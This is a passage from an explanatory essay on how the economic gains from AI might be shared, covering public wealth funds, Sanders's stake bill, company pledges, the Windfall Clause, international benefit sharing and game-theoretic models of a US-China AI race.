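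The necessary tax could be very high. If all income came from capital, a flat tax with the revenue divided equally would lower the Gini coefficient by the same percentage as the tax rate. Trammell and Patel roughly guessed that the Gini coefficient would be 0.95 under full automation. A tax of about 56% would be needed to lower it to 0.42, the level for American incomes before redistribution. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how investors would respond, so their model cannot show whether a country could collect that much.

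### The bill for a 50% public stake

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the most ambitious American proposal. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, including any that reached that size later. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business.

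The shares would go into a public wealth fund run by seven commissioners. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners could use the public's votes to block company decisions they thought harmful. Each year the fund would pay out 5% of its value, partly in cash and partly to fund services such as health care, education and housing.

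Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices. If it paid out a more cautious 4%, and all of it went to 340 million people as cash, each would receive

$7 trillion × 0.04 / 340 million ≈ $820

The payment rises and falls with the shares:

| Value of the fund | Each person's payment at 4% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 trillion (shares fall by half) | $410 | $515 |
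| $7 trillion | $820 | $1,030 |
| $70 trillion (shares grow tenfold) | $8,200 | $10,300 |

If the shares returned about 4% a year after inflation, a 4% payout could continue more or less indefinitely, but a 5% payout would shrink the fund by more than a quarter in 30 years.

A payment of $820 would help a poor family but could not replace wages. Americans earn more than $15 trillion a year in pay and benefits, so if AI reduced this by a tenth, workers would lose over five times what the fund paid out. After tenfold growth, a family of four would receive about $33,000, roughly the official poverty line for a household that size.

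The fund would work somewhat like insurance, because its shares should rise if AI companies take over much of the economy. But the shares might not rise even if AI replaced workers, because competition could keep AI companies' profits low. In Britain, railway shares crashed in the late 1840s while the railways kept spreading. The bill's summary claims that companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would still lose as much as any other owner of half the shares, and people who had come to rely on its payments would receive less.

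Another problem is that technology companies pay very small dividends. The blogger Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that the government would therefore have to sell shares to raise cash, which would reduce its influence over the companies. Suppose dividends came to 0.5% of the shares' value. To pay out 4%, the fund would have to sell 3.5% of its shares every year. Its 50% stake would fall to about 25% after 20 years, so the government would lose influence, but gradually. The commissioners could also vote for higher dividends, which would leave the companies less money for research. Sanders might not mind, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

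Roll Call (2026) judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Where the other American proposals stand

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The Decoder points out that OpenAI did not explain who would finance the fund. The paper also suggested higher taxes on large capital gains and lasting AI profits, and possibly on automated labour. It described these ideas as early and exploratory. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund.

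OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested public shareholdings to President Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares if other large AI companies did the same. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that 5% of six such companies would be worth about $800 billion. A 4% payout would provide $94 per person a year. If the government instead sold a tenth of the shares each year while prices rose by 10% annually, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years, which is small beside a national debt on course to pass $48 trillion by 2030. Cameron cites a later report that Altman had rejected the plan in private, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still supports it.

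Trump ordered officials to draft plans for a national wealth fund in 2025. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". His administration has already taken stakes in other companies, including 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a board seat. When TIME asked Trump in an interview published in October about similar stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July, a source had told Reuters that Anthropic had held no talks with the administration about a stake.

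The investor Brad Gerstner favors voluntary gifts to individual children. He was the main architect of Trump Accounts, investment accounts for Americans under 18 that opened on 4 July 2026. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born between 2025 and 2028, and companies and rich people can add money or shares. Michael and Susan Dell have pledged $6.25 billion. In October Elon Musk promised every child in America one share of SpaceX, worth about $147. Gerstner expects another $100 billion in gifts within a year, according to The Western Journal's *Major CEO Predicts Another $100 Billion Is Heading Toward Trump Accounts*.

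Dividing $100 billion among 73 million children would give each about $1,370. A $147 share that grew by 7% a year after inflation would be worth about $500 after 18 years. These gifts are useful, but they don't help a 50-year-old who loses a job. They also give families little control. According to Money Talks News' *Billionaires Are Gifting Stock to Children. Is It a Trick or Treat?*, donated shares carry no voting rights, and families cannot sell them for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first. CBS News' *We Ask the Inventor of Trump Accounts* reports that nearly 90% of parents had not signed up, and that Musk's promise covers only children with active accounts. The Treasury wants to enrol up to 60 million children automatically, which would largely solve the sign-up problem.

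Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a fund for the public benefit, and its board could add 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline it has yet to announce. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that shareholders must approve the plan and that the money could go to charities or directly to people. If the company were worth $2 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $100 billion. Mother Jones' *One SpaceX share per child* (2026) dismisses such pledges as a distraction from regulation. They could be worth having even if they are a distraction, but people outside the companies can't count on further pledges.

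In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that very capable AI could make growth easy and sharing it the main economic problem. He favours wage insurance, which tops up the income of people who have to take worse-paid jobs, and measures that slow job losses, such as tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. If demand for labour fell permanently, governments could tax the relevant companies or capital gains to pay for a basic income, or set up capital accounts for everyone.

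The page for Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a company framework, published with the essay, that ties the government's response to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would let more people hold capital accounts and let those accounts include stakes in AI companies. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance. It would introduce basic income and public wealth funds only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. Congress has not enacted these recommendations.

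Unemployment is an imperfect trigger because inequality can widen even at full employment. Under the framework, governments should also watch wages and the labour share. But by the time unemployment reached record levels, AI companies might already be far more valuable and their owners far more powerful.

### Will people invest, work and stay?

Taking half the shares of successful companies could discourage people from starting them. Suppose investors can put $100 million into a new AI company that has a 10% chance of being worth $1.5 billion and will otherwise fail. They can expect $150 million on average, so the investment is worthwhile. If they know the government will take half of the shares once the company succeeds, they can expect only $75 million and will keep their money. Each company would pay Sanders's tax only once, but every new company would face it.

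Norway combines high taxes with investment. It takes 78% of the profits from oil production, but also lets companies deduct what they invest and refunds much of the tax value of their losses, so the state bears a similar share of the costs. If the American government likewise paid half of the $100 million, private investors would risk $50 million for an expected $75 million and would go ahead. The government would have to share in failures as well as successes, which is harder to explain to voters. Norway also has an advantage that a government taxing AI would lack, because oil fields cannot be moved to another country.

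Critics of Sanders's bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved its legal home but kept its managers in the US or kept most of its shareholders. However, it could not stop investors from backing a new company in another country. Existing data centres would be slow to move because they need land, power and specialised buildings, but companies could build the next ones elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues mention the alternative of basing each company's contribution on its sales inside the country, so that moving its headquarters would not reduce what it owes.

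When profits move abroad, a government loses tax revenue but still receives dividends on shares it already owns, which is one advantage of ownership over taxation. The risk of capital flight is therefore greatest between the day a government announces that it will take shares and the day it receives them.

Cash payments might also discourage people from working. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on overall employment, though more people worked part-time. Larger payments may have more effect. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that when 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years, the share of them in the labour force was 2 percentage points lower than among people who received $50 a month.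 This is a modest drawback while the economy needs human workers, and would hardly matter if machines could do everything.

### When the owner is also the regulator

A state that owns shares in AI companies profits when they grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, giving the government a financial reason to help the company. A 50% stake would create a much larger conflict of interest. If a new safety rule reduced share prices by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and each person's annual payment would fall by about $82. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies like the idea of a public fund partly because it could protect them from regulation and competition.

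A fund meant to reduce inequality by paying citizens from its shares in AI companies could also make war harder to prevent, because it could strengthen the public's interest in winning the AI race. If the United States and China agreed to limit the compute for training AI, American AI companies might lose value, and every voter would notice a smaller payment. Chinese officials might then find it harder to believe that Washington would keep the agreement.

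Sanders would reply that voting shares let the public restrain companies from inside. One of the seven commissioners would have expertise in AI safety, and the commission's mandate would include public safety as well as financial solvency. The commission could put safety first, but its members would then have to defend paying everyone in the country less.

Norway's fund largely avoids the conflict because it invests only outside Norway, in thousands of companies, so the government rarely regulates what the fund owns. An American fund that held mainly American AI companies would own companies that its own government regulates. OpenAI's idea of investing across the whole economy would reduce this conflict, and the fund would also gain if the profits from AI went to the companies that use it. But someone has to pay for the investments. Norway had a budget surplus from oil, while economists quoted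 by Zuckerman warn that the US, which runs a deficit, would have to borrow. Taking shares in AI companies as a tax would avoid the borrowing, but the government would then own companies it regulates, and the fund would miss out on profits that went to companies that use AI.

Politicians could also misuse the fund. A president who controlled its commissioners could reward friendly companies and punish critical ones. The bill tries to prevent this by limiting each party to four of the seven seats, but the commission's formal independence may not be enough. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two independent agencies while they challenged their removals in court.

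Voluntary deals between the president and individual companies seem riskier still. Supporters of the bill at LPE Project, a forum for left-leaning legal scholars, call such deals a form of corruption, because a company could offer shares in return for favourable treatment. A law that required the same percentage of shares from every company would leave less room for bargaining. Giving the shares directly to citizens would leave even less, but small shareholders seldom vote, so managers might face little control from anyone.

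### Before or after the market pays out

Redistribution means taxing or transferring income after the market has paid it out, for example through cash payments. Predistribution means spreading ownership, skills or access beforehand so that market incomes are less unequal, for example by giving people personal shares of capital. A public wealth fund lies between the two, since it spreads ownership but still needs politicians to pass on the income.

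Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue for putting predistribution first in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*. They criticise plans such as the Windfall Clause for waiting until a few people have become extremely rich, because those people could use their wealth to avoid or repeal the obligation to share it. Besides wider share ownership, they suggest pooling compute, supporting open-source AI, making new models work in more languages, and favouring applications that extend what workers can do. They admit that these measures could slow growth for a time, for instance if tax incentives favoured assistants for ordinary people over services for large firms.

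Some of these measures depend on continued demand for people's work. Training and better tools can raise a nurse's wage while hospitals still need nurses, but they would do little for wages if machines could provide all the care. People who owned assets could still earn income from them. Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, sell or donate. Someone who sold their share would receive cash, as with a basic income, but the amount would depend on the price of compute. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so somebody would have to keep replacing them.

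The case for giving citizens shares in AI companies early is stronger politically than financially. Workers still have influence, and a law that gave everybody a modest stake would create millions of owners with a reason to defend it. The common financial argument, that the shares are still cheap, is only partly right because their prices already include the growth that investors expect. Buying them now would still insure a government against AI doing better than expected.

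Predistribution works too slowly to replace redistribution. A parent who has just been laid off cannot pay the rent with a share that their child cannot sell for five years. A person with a disability may also need far more than an equal share. Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may be necessary and present their proposals as a complement to it.

A government could also commit now to taxes that adjust automatically to economic changes. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests that fiscal rules may need to adapt because nobody knows how large the changes will be. For example, a law might raise the tax on capital income by one percentage point for every point that the labour share fell, and divide the revenue equally among citizens. If AI changed little, the tax would hardly rise. If the labour share fell from 50% to 20%, the rate would rise by 30 points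 without a new vote. A later legislature could still repeal the law, as Alaska's politicians cut the dividend, so it would be safer to put part of the revenue into shares that citizens own.

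## How could the gains be shared across borders?

A law like Sanders's bill would pay only Americans. Garment workers in Dhaka who lost their jobs to machines in Ohio would own no part of the fund and have no vote on how to spend it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because people have a human right to share in scientific progress. But they accept that the human rights argument loses its force once people's basic needs are met, and that it leaves open whether governments or companies should pay. Some proposals would have governments pay, and others would have companies pay.

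### A promise made before anyone has won

The best-known proposal for companies is the Windfall Clause. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. The contract would compare a company's annual profit before tax with the output of the whole world economy, so the thresholds would rise as the world grew richer. The rates work like income tax brackets, and each applies only to the profit inside its bracket:

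| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration, and the final rates might be very different. A company with profits of 2% of world output would give nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9% and 20% of the last 1%:

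(0.1% × 0) + (0.9% × 0.01) + (1% × 0.2) = 0.209% of world output

The company would give away about 10% of its profits. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company with profits equal to 2% of it would earn $2.4 trillion and give away about $250 billion. The main donor countries gave $212 billion in official aid in 2024. The $250 billion would come to about $30 each if split equally among everyone alive, or about a dollar a day each if split among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

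The 1% rate in the second bracket raises little money, but it lets everyone practise before the sums become large. It also makes it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. In 2018, only the oil company Saudi Aramco would have owed anything. Alphabet, which made about $159 billion before tax in 2025, would now owe a few hundred million dollars. It would have to earn about seven and a half times as much to reach the 20% bracket.

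A tax would have more democratic legitimacy than a private contract and might be easier to enforce, and O'Keefe and colleagues would welcome one. But a government that taxes an AI company will spend most of the money on its own citizens. The main advantage of a private contract is that the money can go to people in any country.

### Why a company might sign

A company that commits early to sharing very large profits will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Earnings that high would oblige it to give $488 billion a year. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they estimate the expected cost at about $650 million, somewhat more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might find it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, and governments might be less inclined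 to tax it heavily or seize its assets. Any such benefits would come decades before it had to pay.

The cost rises quickly as success comes closer. By the same method, a company that saw a 10% chance of owing those sums from 2036 would face an expected cost of about $170 billion. The companies most likely to make enormous profits therefore have the least reason to sign, and much less reason in 2026 than in 2020.

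At least one company has offered to give away windfall profits because it feared the government. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

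The clause would be a contract between the company and a distributor, the body that receives and spends the money. American courts enforce promises to charities fairly readily. Shareholders might still object that directors had no right to give away so much, since courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, require corporate gifts to be reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. He eventually made $5.3 billion from them, which would have been absurd pay if anyone had foreseen it in 2005. No court has ruled on a promise of this kind, and the argument would be much weaker for a company that signed when its windfall already looked likely.

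### Would the promise hold?

The contract could cover the whole corporate group, so that a company could not escape it by moving its profits to a subsidiary. If the company sold its AI to a firm that had not signed, the price would count as profit, and the distributor would get its share of the price instead. The company also could not legally pay everything out to its shareholders first, because it would have to set aside money for its debts.

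These answers are good, but they apply only to companies that have signed. Investors might prefer a rival that can keep all its profits, and the clause would then help the less generous company win. One remedy is to give the distributor non-voting shares instead of cash, so that a company could still raise money by offering new investors a prior claim on its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause may not be worth pursuing if no version of it avoids such perverse incentives.

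A company can also become extremely valuable without reporting much profit. OpenAI lost money in 2025, yet investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). A clause tied to market value would be harder to avoid, but it might require a company to pay when it had made no profit.

The high threshold creates a larger gap. If ten AI companies each earned profits equal to 0.9% of world output, together they would earn 9% and give away 0.08%. A single company with the same total profit would give away 1.6%, or 20 times as much. The clause therefore suits a world where one or two companies earn enormous profits. If the profits were spread across many AI companies, or went to the businesses that use AI, inequality could become extreme without any company owing much. O'Keefe and colleagues accept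 this and say they designed the clause for a narrow set of unlikely outcomes. A lower threshold would cover more outcomes, but fewer companies would sign.

If a company earned 2% of world output, somebody would have to make it pay. It could outspend any opponent in court, and it might bribe or threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide jurisdiction, making the company pay the distributor's legal costs, and giving the distributor access to any AI the company could use to win the case. They admit these measures might fail.

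A more ordinary danger, as OpenAI's history suggests, is that a company may change the terms before the money is due. When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025, after negotiating with regulators, it replaced this cap with a 26% stake for the nonprofit. It could do this without breaking a contract with an outside charity, because none had a right to the excess. The cap would have been harder to remove if the excess had been owed to a distributor independent of the company.

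O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should distribute the money. They want the distributor to spend it effectively, be accountable for its decisions, give the world's people some say and be acceptable to the companies. These aims conflict. Preventing malaria seems to do more good per dollar than handing out cash, but equal payments to everyone allow less favouritism. Sending the money through governments would respect their authority but let some of them steal it. The clause also shares only money, so the company would keep control of its AI.

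### What AI companies have promised instead

No AI company appears to have adopted the Windfall Clause. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to pass on profits above a threshold, and that it was already planning to drop this requirement.

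The nonprofit's 26% stake gives it more than the old cap would have if OpenAI does fairly well, and less if OpenAI does extraordinarily well. Suppose the cap had allowed investors a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap but would get $208 billion from its stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the cap but would get $1.3 trillion from its stake. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* adds that the nonprofit will receive more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation, which would narrow the difference. Still, the change gave up most of the protection against the extreme case that the Windfall Clause is meant to address.

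The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it gave away about $41 million that year, which is roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held. Nearly all of this went to 208 nonprofits across the US, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), so very little left the country.

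In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to give $1 billion within a year. It had earlier committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's dangers, but WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that it set no time frame. If it paid out 5% of its holdings each year, the minimum for most private foundations in the US, it would give over $8 billion a year. It would have to sell shares to raise that much, since most of its wealth is in stock. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would help people everywhere, if they could afford it, but people outside the US have no right to any of the foundation's money.

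The OpenAI Foundation's board also controls OpenAI, so the donor is supervising itself. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of critics, asks whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Under the Windfall Clause, by contrast, an outside body could sue a company that did not pay.

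Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their wealth, as Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. These promises cover only the founders' own shares, and the founders decide who receives the money. Anthropic itself has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, but it has not said how much would go abroad. Unlike the Windfall Clause, gifts like these can do good even if no company ever earns 1% of world output.

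### Money, models, chips and skills

Governments can also share the benefits of AI by giving other countries part of the money, compute, models or know-how it yields. Dennis and colleagues find three motives for this benefit sharing. First, some people want to raise incomes in poorer countries. Second, some want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI for themselves. Third, governments may want allies, customers for their own companies, or restraint from a rival in exchange for access.

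*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines the redistribution of economic gains with the transfer of technology and skills. It also includes stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities, because some of what a government might share could help people do harm.

| Form of sharing | Main merit | Main danger | Can the donor take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Recipients can buy what they need most | Officials may misuse it | Only future payments |
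| Models that users reach over the internet | Recipients need no data centre | Dependence on the supplier | Yes, at once |
| Open-weight models | Recipients can keep and adapt them | Anyone can remove the safeguards | No |
| Cloud compute | Local developers can train and run their own models | Someone may train a dangerous model | Yes |
| Chips | Recipients own the machines | The same, with less supervision | Hardly |
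| Training and know-how | Skills last for decades | Trained people may emigrate | No |

Money is the most flexible way to share the gains, and also the safest, because a cash payment does not show anyone how to make a weapon. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh nevertheless think that sharing technology is often a better way to help, because foreign aid comes with conditions and political distortions. Money and technology suit different problems. A hungry family needs cash, but cash cannot be used to hire a radiologist in a country that has none, where an AI system might be able to read the scans.

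Leading models can be expensive for people in poor countries. In early 2025 ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues suggested charging less in poorer countries, though they noted that customers in rich ones might disguise their location to get the lower price. OpenAI tried this in August 2025, when it began selling a more limited plan in India for 399 rupees (about $4.60) a month. Companies may therefore provide some access for commercial reasons, without any government programme, but they have much less reason to serve villages with no electricity.

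A supplier can also cut off access, as Microsoft did to Nayara Energy, and its government can force it to. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to comply with a US export control directive, and restored them after satisfying the government's safety concerns.

Offering a model over the internet is safer for the rest of the world than letting people download it, because the company can cut off access. It may notice terrorists using the model to design a pathogen and block them, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model they have downloaded. So the forms of sharing that give recipients the most independence also give the donor the least control over misuse. No scheme can avoid this trade-off for the most dangerous models. The trade-off hardly matters for a model that translates medical advice into Hausa, because nobody can do much harm with it.

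Earlier inventions show how much sharing know-how can achieve, but AI is harder to share. The Chamberlen family of London developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than a century, while women died in births that the instrument could have made safer. When a Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let every other manufacturer use the patent for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the design has saved between 250,000 and 350,000 lives in the US alone. Volvo had only its own profits to consider, whereas a developer sharing AI would also have to consider that others could use it to attack a power grid.

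Sharing compute is dangerous, and because compute is scarce, it also leaves the giver with less. Governments could pool it, as European countries pool money for particle physics at CERN, or pay for developers in poorer countries to use commercial clouds. Cloud providers can check whether customers seem to be training a very powerful model, but they can't do this with chips they have shipped abroad. Extra compute might also encourage a country that is behind to join an AI race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

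Each of these resources is of little use without the others. Chips need electricity and engineers, and in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023. Training a leading model could soon cost $1 billion in compute alone, so few poor countries could build one even with help. Adapting an existing model to local languages, crops or diseases is far cheaper. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes shared public infrastructure for this work, with free datasets and compute credits. It also suggests patent pools, in which patent owners license their inventions together on easier terms.

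### Small programmes and large motives

Existing programmes are tiny compared with the sums in the Windfall Clause. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million (about $100 million) to AI for development in Africa. In 2024 the US announced a partnership worth another $100 million to widen access to AI in developing countries. Either sum would come to about 14 cents per person in extreme poverty. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General called for a global fund of $3 billion to build basic AI skills and computing in developing countries.

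Private investment can be larger. In 2024, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. But the companies hope to profit from it, so it is benefit sharing only in a loose sense.

Some developing countries are trying to expand access to AI themselves. India plans to offer its researchers and companies more than 38,000 AI chips as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). India has also proposed a platform called Maitri, through which countries would share compute, data and models. Even if all of India's chips were as powerful as Nvidia H100s, they would have less than half the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. India's chips are enough to train many useful models, but not to compete with the leading American AI developers.

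The largest donors are fairly open about wanting influence. In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, so that fewer countries would depend on America's adversaries. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China lists shared benefits as a principle and promises infrastructure to poorer countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij see such offers as a contest for soft power, like foreign aid but possibly with larger effects, because few other countries have advanced AI to give. They doubt that this contest will make poorer countries more independent.

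Dennis and colleagues are less pessimistic. They think a donor's interests and a recipient's can coincide, and that a government may give more if it expects something back. This seems right for access and money, which can help a clinic in Nairobi whatever the donor's reasons. It is less convincing for independence, because a donor that wants influence benefits when recipients need it. Such a donor will probably prefer sharing that it can withdraw, and may require recipients to use only its own companies' clouds. Whether the recipient could change suppliers, and what it would still own if the donor left, are better tests of independence than the donor's speeches. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a European think tank's paper for the G7 group of rich democracies, recommends investment and training that would give poorer countries alternatives to outside providers.

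India could use its bargaining power to demand better terms and the means to build its own models, as Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest. Smaller countries would have to bargain together.

### Vaccines, aid and the seabed

Sharing has worked best when donors funded it steadily and the goods were not scarce. Gavi, an international alliance that subsidises vaccines for poorer countries, has helped immunise more than a billion children since 2000, mostly with vaccines that rich countries already had plenty of.

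COVAX, the scheme that Gavi helped to run during the Covid-19 pandemic, had to share vaccines when every country wanted them at once. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but had delivered only about one billion by mid-January 2022. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, held back exports during its own outbreak. Chips are scarce in the same way, so a promise to share them might fail when they were needed most. Copying a model doesn't use it up, so although a government might still refuse to share one, it couldn't blame a shortage.

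Influenza offers a more hopeful example. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Four years later the organisation's members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers sign contracts in advance, promising to donate about 10% of future pandemic flu vaccine or sell it at affordable prices. Like the Windfall Clause, the contracts take effect only after a rare event, and they are untested because there has been no flu pandemic since. The manufacturers signed partly because they needed the samples. AI companies need nothing so specific from most poor countries, although they do want customers, data and minerals.

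Development aid is the closest precedent for sharing money across borders. In 1970 the UN set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of their national income. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it. Countries face no penalty for missing the target, and people who would benefit from aid cannot vote in the countries that give it. In 2025 the US closed its aid agency, USAID, within months of a change of government.

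Politics also affects who receives aid and how much good it does. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. In *Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth* (2018), Axel Dreher, Vera Eichenauer and Kai Gehring reported that aid promised during such a term did less for economic growth than other aid. This is some evidence that a donor's motives matter, since a government that wants a vote may not care much whether the project works.

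The treaty on seabed mining is a precedent for agreeing to share wealth before anybody has it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declared the minerals of the deep ocean floor the common heritage of mankind and created an international authority to license mining and share the proceeds. It also required mining companies to sell their technology to the authority and to developing countries on fair terms. The US refused to sign, largely because of the mining rules. In 1994 other countries dropped the compulsory transfer of technology to win over the industrial states, many of which then joined. The US has still not ratified the convention. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits under American law for mining that the authority has not approved.

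The convention even contains a rising scale of payments for oil and minerals that a country extracts from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. The country owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site, 1% of the value in the sixth year, and one percentage point more each year up to 7%. States accepted this when nobody was producing anything there, much as O'Keefe and colleagues hope AI companies will sign before they have a windfall. No country has yet had to pay, so the scale is untested. In the dispute over deep-sea mining, the US had some of the best mining technology and could stay out of the convention, which suggests how a similar arrangement for AI could fail.

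## What could keep rival states from fighting over AI?

The United States could stay out of the seabed treaty because it expected to do well enough without it. If the US and China each thought the same about an agreement to restrain AI, neither would sign. The prospects for an agreement therefore depend largely on what a country would gain by racing ahead while its rival held back.

### Two kinds of race

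In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each decide whether to develop AGI at a steady pace or to race, neglecting safety to go faster. Exactly one of them gets AGI first. Racing improves a country's chance of being first but endangers both countries, for instance because engineers may lose control of a hastily built system.

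Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, its chance is 75%. A race by either country costs both of them 10. The expected payoffs are then as follows, with the American payoff first in each pair:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| US races | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

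In this prisoner's dilemma, the US and China each gain by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 50, although each would have got 60 if neither had raced.

Now suppose racing is more dangerous and costs each country 40:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 60, 60 | 0, 40 |
| US races | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

The rivalry over AI is a trust dilemma. Each country does best by holding back if the other does too, but it will race if it expects the other to race.

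Let *A* be the value of coming first, *B* the value of coming second, *c* the shared cost of racing, and *x* the chance that a country that holds back will still beat one that races. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

In the example, the left side is 0.25 × 80 = 20. If *c* is above 20, a country gains by holding back as long as it thinks its rival will do the same with a probability greater than 20/*c*. It needs to be more than 50% confident if *c* is 40, but only more than 10% confident if *c* is 200.

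*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, because the assumptions used to justify racing also imply that it is extremely dangerous. Supporters of racing believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If they are right, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. An AI that could defeat a great power's army would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature.

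This alone does not settle the matter, because a larger prize also makes racing more tempting. Katzke and Futerman's argument works because they assume that governments want security more than dominance, and that nobody builds superintelligence if both sides hold back. In the RAND model, somebody always gets AGI, so a country that holds back may still come second. A government that wanted to dominate the world, or thought that its rival did, could be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

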